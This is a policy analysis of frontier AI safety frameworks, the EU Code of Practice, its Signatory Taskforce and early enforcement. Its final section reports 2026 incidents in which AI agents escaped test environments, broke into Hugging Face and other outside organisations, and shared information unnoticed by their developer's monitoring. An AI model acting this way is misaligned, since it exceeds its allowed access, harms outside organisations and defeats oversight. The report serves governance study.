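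Deciding whether a model has passed even the lower threshold is difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. As a precaution, Anthropic has applied the safeguards for the lower threshold to the models concerned since May 2025.

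These safeguards, called ASL-3, include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it has security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. At the higher threshold, protections at least as strong must cover a wider range of uses. The policy recommends that the whole industry go further and protect models against well-funded attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to do this alone.

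The last step is approval. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Normally the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public-benefit purpose, learn of the decision afterwards. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, according to Anthropic's online version history (2026).

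The same history shows how easily the standard can change. In February the higher threshold concerned significant help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In May Anthropic changed it to the ability to replace scarce experts, for weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold covers less destructive weapons but probably requires a more capable model. If a regulator had asked in March and again in June whether a model had passed the threshold, the question would have referred to a different threshold each time.

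### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Governments adopted the idea almost immediately. In October 2023, days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed nine processes for them to consider. Many leading companies had already committed to six of these that July. The first process, "responsible capability scaling", was a general version of what Anthropic had just published. Developers would assess the risks, set thresholds, attach safeguards to each threshold, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

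The British paper proposed more than most frameworks have since adopted. It called for thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one, and it suggested that developers tell the government when a model did. But the government stressed that it was not mandating any of these policies and thought developers were best placed to decide which ones applied to them.

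At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a framework before the following summit, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. No regulator could enforce these commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

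The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 made company safety frameworks part of a legal system. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission and the board of member states have confirmed that signatories can show compliance with the AI Act by following the Code.

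Following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that only a formal European standard would do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry. A company that has not signed the Code must still meet its duties under Article 55, but it can choose how. The AI Office will probably compare the company's approach with the Code, since the Office has no other detailed account of what those duties involve.

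California took a different route with SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025. The legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces this finding. The act turned the voluntary practice into a duty for large developers, which must now publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

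A law that punishes companies for breaking their safety commitments gives them a reason to commit to less. If a framework commits the developer to pausing when a model passes a threshold, failing to pause is a violation, but if the developer only says it "may consider" pausing, it is hard to see what would count as one. The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but legal departments will still want to avoid it.

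Companies have also started to separate their legal obligations from their voluntary public commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, serves both as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU's Code calls for. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use and covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. This separation is legitimate, and using a single document for two jurisdictions saves effort. But a regulator that reads only the legal document may miss the company's more ambitious rules, which the company can drop without breaking a law.

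### What the Code adds

The Code's main addition is a requirement that companies give their safety documents to the AI Office. The Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk, which its drafters assumed between five and fifteen companies would make. A company must finalise its framework no later than two weeks before releasing such a model and send the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. It must also submit a Model Report by the release date. If the model is among the company's most capable and continues to change, the company must update the report at least every six months.

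The chapter also makes frameworks more specific. Capability tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can do today. The developer must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached, leave a safety margin in case tests miss something, and record the reason for each change to the framework. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed its own rules and list the cases in which it did not. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

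In the Model Report, the developer justifies that decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would fail. The developer also provides all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing only flattering examples. The report must also describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, so an official can ask about a test before the developer runs it.

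After release, a developer must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and in most cases it can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. If no outside evaluator tested the model before release, the developer must explain why in its Model Report. Each signatory also names the attackers it intends to withstand, from criminals to its own employees, and chooses security measures to match. A model is exempt from these security requirements if it is weaker than one that anybody can already download.

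For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines by type of harm:

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape from the developer's control | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

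The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report an incident than one that watches its models closely, unless someone else notices the incident first. The developer then provides updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Otherwise, lawyers would have a strong reason to argue that an incident was not serious.

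Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for risk within the company into four roles. If tests for biological risk on a new model look worrying, the executive responsible for that risk, perhaps the head of research, has to deal with it. A second executive, who must not run research or products, supports and monitors that work. An internal auditor or similar officer gives the board assurance about whether the whole system is adequate, and a board committee oversees all of it. Under the Code, a company with this structure is presumed to have met the measure, though companies may arrange things differently.

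Companies evidently needed help allocating responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. It interprets the legal text, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. This gives the AI Office something more precise to discuss than whether a company has a good "risk culture". Few companies had set out these responsibilities in writing in 2025. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Anthropic's described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

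### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' practices on each criterion.

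| | Median company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low absolute scores should be read with some caution, because the benchmark comes from SaferAI's own proposal for how AI risk management should look, and no AI company has had decades to learn from accidents as airlines have. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do, so a company that promises little but tests thoroughly would score badly.

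Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions. Most frameworks hedged important steps, including a pause in development, with phrases like "as appropriate". Some became weaker between versions without explanation. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

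### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic received the highest score in the ratings published in December 2025, but two months later it removed its best-known commitment. Its original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the model's capabilities advance faster than the safety procedures. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, has no such requirement. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned the more demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

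Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. It also had practical reasons, since tests could not clearly show when a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security standard alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member defended the change as a refusal to lock the company into commitments made in advance.

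Anthropic replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and the Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Some critics thought Anthropic had broken its promises. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the broken promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also negative at first but became more sympathetic. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to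 cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards.

They identify another problem with the old policy that matters to regulators. Passing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had passed, so it had a reason to conclude that the model had not. Any rule, including a law, has this weakness if it attaches a heavy penalty to a result that the developer reports about itself and nobody else can check.

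Williams and Freund still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact, and that other companies may copy its retreat without publishing similar reports. They also think a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. This last point is the strongest. For the reasons Anthropic gives, a private promise to pause will not survive serious competition, so a pause rule has to bind every leading developer.

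The Code already contains something like that rule for its signatories. Anthropic remains a signatory, so it has agreed not to proceed with a model in the EU unless it finds the systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and these might refer to what rivals are doing.

### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer judge its model by how much risk it adds to that already posed by competitors' models. The developer can then relax its safeguards, or release a model it would otherwise hold back, because a competitor has already released something as dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's current policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if this kind of argument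 plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

The argument has some force for misuse. If anyone can already get detailed help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company that blocks the same help protects few people and loses customers. The argument has much less force for accidents. Suppose five developers each run a model that has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster by acting on its own, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 4.9 per cent a year. The fifth developer adds almost as much to that chance as the first, so the risk the other four were already taking does not excuse its own.

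The AI Office gave its view on 17 July 2026, at a meeting of companies that had signed the Code. According to Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a bulletin of the trade association techUK, the Office said that a developer could rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. Maiziere told techUK's members that this made the clause much narrower than some people had assumed. A shorter account, CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, agrees on the main point. Neither account reports what would count as exceptional or how much evidence a company would need.

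Evidence is hard to get, because a developer seldom knows what safeguards a rival has or how well they work. The AI Office knows more, since it receives unredacted Model Reports from every signatory with a systemic-risk model. If a company shows the Office that a competitor has released an unsafe model, the sensible response is usually to act against the competitor, because letting the first company weaken its safeguards to match would leave the public with two unsafe models. The clause makes more sense when the Office cannot act against the rival, for example because the rival does not sell in the EU.

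### Who should write the rules

These standards began as rules that companies wrote for themselves, and some people see the result as regulatory capture. *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice* (Bryson, 2025) describes a worry that the drafting of the Code was a "Trojan Horse". The worry was that amateurs in regulation, many of them paid now or in the past by companies that oppose EU digital rules, were bypassing the normal legislative process. Defenders usually reply that nobody outside the companies yet knows what works, and that a legislature that invented its own tests in 2023 would probably have chosen worse ones.

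Industry supplied the form of the finished Code, but regulators and outside experts added a good deal to its contents. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies and civil society commented over several rounds. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The gap between Measure 8.1 and what companies had written about risk officers supports that judgment.

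Capture is a more serious concern where the Code leaves decisions to developers, who still choose their own tiers and their own definitions of acceptable risk. If nobody else knows what works, that is a good reason to let companies try different tests and safeguards, especially as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the field is too young for every method to suit every developer. But it does not justify letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. How large a chance of a catastrophe the public should accept is not a technical question, and working at an AI company gives nobody a special right to answer it. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' arguments for safety are adequate.

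Unlike Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires the state to ratify a framework before it takes effect. A signatory to the Code finalises its own framework and then notifies the AI Office, which can object. Since August 2026, the Office can also use its legal powers if the framework falls short of Article 55. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even with fewer, it could ask each company why its framework lacks something a competitor has adopted. Stelling and colleagues' figures suggest that pressing this question alone on every criterion could triple the median score.

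## The EU's Signatory Taskforce and the year before enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. For the first twelve months, the AI Office could neither compel them to answer questions nor fine them for ignoring it, so it had to rely on persuasion. Halfway through that period, it convened the Signatory Taskforce, a standing group for companies that have signed the Code of Practice. The Taskforce is the closest thing the EU has to the regular dialogue that Parliament proposed in 2023.

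### A year without powers

The AI Act had called for the Code by 2 May 2025, but the drafters finished it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The final version contained 40 measures by the count of EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. No company could have built new security controls in three weeks, and the European Commission did not expect any to. In its published answers to developers' questions, the Commission promised that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory with unfinished measures as breaking its commitments. The Office would assume good faith and help the company finish them.

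Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, saw the period at first hand and calls the supervisory approach up to August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His account fits what the Commission had promised, though someone who represents developers may be inclined to think well of a gentle regulator. He also reports that the Office expected companies to have used the time to work out whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk, write the documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. Three weeks after its powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information.

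A company could have done nothing during the year, but the fixed end date made this less attractive. In Scholz's game, a firm like the one in the worked example would comply if it expected a sanction within a year, but not if the Office needed another year after that to discover the breach. What the Office learned before enforcement began was therefore important, because it could shorten this second delay.

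### What signing buys

The Commission's main offer to developers was a different kind of supervision. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it told them that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they adhered to the Code. This gives a company a list of measures to prepare for, where the Act itself offers only general duties. The Commission's answers to developers also describe what happens to companies that stay out:

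| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | By following the Code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain |
| What the AI Office checks | Adherence to the Code | Whether the company's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Requests for information and model access | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout the model's life |
| Measures unfinished just after signing | The Office assumes good faith | No equivalent promise |
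| Taskforce | May join | Cannot join |

A developer that hasn't signed the Code can explain its approach with a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the Code and accounts for the differences. The developer may therefore still have to review the Code in detail.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the first signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation of smaller fines has a basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

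That accusation is partly right, because a code is not entirely voluntary if refusing to sign it brings more questions from the authority that can fine you. But the Commission's reason is fair, since the Office knows less about how a non-signatory operates and has to find out. The extra requests would become a punishment only if they continued after the company had given a full and convincing explanation.

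The arrangement also avoids the problem Scholz described, of watching cooperative firms more closely than evasive ones, because the Office plans to give more scrutiny to firms that share less information. But it could not back this plan with binding demands until August 2026. For the first year, signatories took on detailed commitments, while companies that refused them faced only the prospect of closer scrutiny later.

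A company that signs can withdraw at any time. It would lose the lighter treatment, but it would not break the law by leaving.

### The Taskforce's rules

The AI Office announced the Taskforce on 2 February 2026 and published its rules of procedure in a document called the Vademecum. According to *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, the members are signatories that choose to join, and the AI Office chairs. The Taskforce must meet at least once a year. Only the AI Office can convene meetings, but members can request them, so a company that is unsure how to apply a measure can ask for one before the annual session.

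The Taskforce may discuss how to apply the Code in practice, comment on draft guidance, exchange views on technical developments, and collect research and advice from independent experts. None of these functions involves making decisions, so even if every member agreed that a certain test satisfied the Code, the Office could still disagree. Members' comments on draft guidance do not replace the formal public consultation, but they may still matter, because a company that comments before the public sees a draft can influence which options the public gets to comment on.

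The Office has promised to register each meeting and publish a high-level summary, subject to commercial confidentiality. This goes further than Parliament's 2023 clause, which required no minutes. In most other respects the Taskforce is weaker than what Parliament proposed, because national authorities are not members and no law requires the Office to convene it. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists the governance bodies that the AI Act established as the AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel. The Taskforce is not among them, so the Commission could let it lapse without changing the law.

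Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, compares the Signatory Taskforce to the Permanent Taskforce under the EU's code on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups signed the disinformation code alongside the platforms, so they are members of its taskforce, but only developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

### Four meetings

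The Taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, shortly before it was publicly announced. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined, as had most other signatories. The Taskforce met again on 13 March and 27 March, and a fourth time on 17 July, sixteen days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Four meetings in under six months is far more than the rules require, which suggests that both sides found them worth attending.

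The July meeting is the best documented. Besides giving its narrow reading of marginal-risk clauses, the AI Office presented ways to learn about risk from how people use a model after release. CADE, a project that reports on digital policy, describes usage data as a complement to pre-release tests. In testing for cyberattack risk, for example, a developer might try a few thousand harmful requests and find that the model refuses nearly all of them. After release, some users may split an attack into twenty routine programming tasks that look harmless and that the testers didn't think to try. A developer that studies patterns of use might notice the attack.

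This kind of monitoring has limits. A company that lets people download its model cannot see what they do with it, and chatbot conversations contain personal data that developers cannot search freely. Usage data would help the Office most for the models where that data is hardest to get.

The meeting also covered copyright. EPRS counts five copyright measures in the Code, including one on respecting website owners' objections to having their content collected. Many owners state these objections in robots.txt, a file listing the pages that web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) should not visit. Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how they treat robots.txt files. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, they must also let affected rightsholders receive automatic notice when this information changes.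 Without this notice, a newspaper that had blocked a developer's crawler in March might not learn that the company had started using a second one in May.

Another copyright measure requires each signatory to name a contact point for rightsholders' complaints and to handle each complaint diligently and within a reasonable time, unless it is clearly unfounded. The Code does not define a reasonable time, so one company might answer a photographer in two weeks while another takes six months. Signatories and the Office can agree on a standard without anyone revealing how a model works, and rightsholders may well have views on it too.

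Harmful manipulation is a much harder subject. It is one of four systemic risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It covers using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions. Developers disagree on whether to treat it as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. Testing for it is difficult because persuasion is usually legal and often desirable, as when a chatbot talks someone into seeing a doctor. As late as November 2026, the Act's panel of independent scientists was still deciding what its initial work on the subject would cover, according to the European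 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Aggregate forecasts

Some questions about AI risk, such as when a model will reach the next level of dangerous capability, concern the whole industry, and no single company can answer them. Under the Code, each developer estimates when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on aggregate forecasts, which combine the estimates of several developers.

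Suppose three developers have agreed on a definition of a tier for cyberattacks that none of their models has reached. Developer A estimates a 50 per cent chance that its own models will reach it within six months, B estimates 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. From the average of about 27 per cent, C learns that its rivals expect faster progress than it does, and it may want to prepare its safeguards sooner.

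The average is much less useful to an official who has to prepare for the first such model, whoever makes it. The official needs the chance that at least one developer passes the tier. If the three outcomes are independent, that is

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.64,

or 64 per cent. They are probably not independent, because developers buy similar chips and copy each other's methods. If B and C succeed only in cases where A does too, the chance is 50 per cent. At the other extreme, if no two developers would ever pass the tier in the same six months, it is 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 per cent. The same three estimates are therefore compatible with anything from 50 to 80 per cent, and an official who planned around the average would be badly unprepared in every case.

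The example assumes a shared definition of the tier, but developers write their own. If A's models have reached the second of three levels and B's the first of five, their forecasts refer to different events, and the average describes neither. Forecasts are of limited use until developers have a few tiers in common. A Taskforce could do the tedious work of agreeing on them.

An average can also reveal information about individual forecasts. A, which contributed 50 per cent, can multiply the average by three and subtract its own figure to learn that B's and C's forecasts add up to 30 per cent. With only two developers, each could work out the other's forecast exactly. It would be safer for the AI Office to collect the forecasts privately and publish a rounded range.

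### What rivals may tell each other

A company's estimate of when its model will reach a new capability is also a clue about when it will release the model, and competition law restricts what rivals can share about such plans. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordination between companies that restrict competition, and companies can breach it just by exchanging information. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Dutch mobile phone operators, that a single meeting between competitors could be enough for a breach.

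The most relevant precedent is a car industry case from 2021, when the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the collusion. The three companies had held regular technical meetings about systems for cleaning diesel exhaust. They agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

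Developers could fall into the same kind of arrangement while discussing safety. If five companies agreed at a meeting that nobody would test for more than the Code demands, they would be restricting competition on safety much as the carmakers restricted it on emissions. An official's presence would not automatically make the agreement legal. An agreement to delay dangerous models until safeguards are ready would benefit the public, but it might also look like coordination on release dates. This risk gives companies a respectable reason to avoid the topics on which collective action would help most. The AI Office can avoid part of the problem by asking each company separately and then telling them all what it expects, as it did with marginal-risk clauses.

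Trade secrets also limit what developers say in the Taskforce. A developer will not describe how its classifiers fail, or which internal test alarmed its staff, in front of competitors such as Google and OpenAI. It can tell the Office in its framework and Model Report, which EU law requires the Office to keep confidential. Candid discussion therefore takes place between the Office and one company at a time, while the Taskforce is better suited to questions of interpretation that all signatories share.

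### Who is in the room

The 21 full signatories on the European Commission's list range from Google and Microsoft to small European firms that are unlikely to build a model that poses systemic risk. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 in February 2026. Some names on an older version of the Commission's list, such as Accexible, are no longer there, but the most important developers have stayed.

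The gaps in who has signed the Code are more troubling than the shrinking list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer has signed either. Meta and several Chinese companies have released powerful models that anyone can download, and a signatory would most naturally cite these models to argue that a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. The Taskforce can discuss how its members should respond to such rivals but cannot question the rivals themselves.

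Civil society has no seat on the Taskforce. The Taskforce may seek outsiders' views, but it decides when to ask, and an invited expert falls far short of the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. Outsiders can also contribute through the Advisory Forum, which held its second meeting on 16 November 2026, and the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on enforcement. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, after developers had met the Office three times as a group.

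Similar complaints arose while the Code was still in draft. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that developers had privileged access. The companies attended dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while many other participants could do little more in meetings than submit questions online and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance. It justified them on the grounds that the Code was mainly addressed to developers, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. When the Code came out, the Commission stressed in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that 13 independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

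The Commission's justification is good for questions such as whether a team can assemble a given set of test results within five days, because developers know that best. It is poor for questions such as how rightsholders should find out about a crawler, where developers have no special knowledge. The figure of 1,000 stakeholders does not disprove the campaigners' complaint about unequal influence, because many of those stakeholders could have had little. Still, the safety chapter went well beyond what companies were already doing, so developers did not get everything they wanted, whatever access they had.

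### Signs of influence

Since July 2026, Taskforce members can no longer plausibly claim not to know how the AI Office reads marginal-risk clauses. Before enforcement began, the Office had also used the Taskforce to discuss practical difficulties with most of the companies it would be questioning. This probably prevented some misunderstandings on both sides.

It is much harder to find a safeguard that a company added because of a meeting. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, at the end of July, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. But enforcement was due to start two days later, and OpenAI had signed the Code a year earlier, so it had good reasons to do this even without the Taskforce. The European Commission's October report on Measure 8.1 is the sort of guidance that members' questions might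 have prompted, but its abstract does not mention the Taskforce.

The published accounts of the July meeting describe what the AI Office presented but attribute no position to any company, so an outsider cannot tell whether any developer objected to the narrow reading of marginal-risk clauses or promised to change its framework. But the Office receives the frameworks, with the reasons for each change. If three companies tightened their marginal-risk clauses after 17 July and gave the meeting as the reason, the Office could publish that number without naming the companies or revealing a trade secret.

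## From dialogue to formal demands after the 2026 agent incidents

On 16 July 2026, the day before the Taskforce's fourth meeting, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, did not yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation. Before the end of the month, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that Anthropic had meant to keep away from real systems.

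Since 2025, the European Commission's AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August, the Commission called these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and said it expected to continue or intensify them afterwards. It would use its powers where the dialogues were "not sufficient". OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code of Practice and were already in contact with the Office, so their cases are a good test of when the Commission moves from dialogue to its formal powers.

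| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in |
| 31 July | A Commission official says both companies reported their incidents to it before they became public |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says the EU can recall models in extreme cases |
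| 18 September | News emerges that OpenAI filed no report on an earlier incident |
| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January |

### What the companies volunteered

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission early warning of the incidents. "We have been informed by the two providers of incidents bilaterally", an official told reporters on 31 July, as quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. At that point, the Commission could not have punished either company for staying silent.

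Voluntary contact had produced other results. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, Sharecast News (2026) reported. Talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing newer models from both companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

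But the companies decided what to report. On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI had formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but filed no report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The researchers believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

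Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI had not.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read the duty narrowly. Regular dialogue should help settle this kind of doubt, since an official can tell a company which incidents the Office expects it to report. After a year of talks, either no official had told OpenAI this or OpenAI had not acted on it.

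Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes a conference talk on 5 August in which two OpenAI employees reconstructed the break-in. The company's monitoring had missed that its agents were sharing information with each other. Staff found out about two months later, because of an unrelated outage.

### The first requests

Mätzler reports that the AI Office's requests of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information". Some outlets date them to 29 August, the Saturday of the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about them on LinkedIn. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received a request. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, as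 Borak notes in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

"Simple" describes the legal form of the request, and EU competition law uses the same term. Under that law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. To fine a company for not answering, the Commission must first repeat the request in a binding decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes what looks like a similar procedure under the AI Act. Companies are legally required to answer, but if one does not, the Commission sends another request, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

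A simple request is therefore a fairly gentle measure, although, unlike a conversation, it carries the risk of a fine for a misleading answer.

Some of the questions were about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers secure their models and the buildings that house them against model theft by a person or an AI. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

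The other questions concerned copyright and went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered the Commission's informal questions on the subject. This is the clearest example of escalation in the episode, because the Office used its legal powers to ask again after some companies did not reply to its informal questions.

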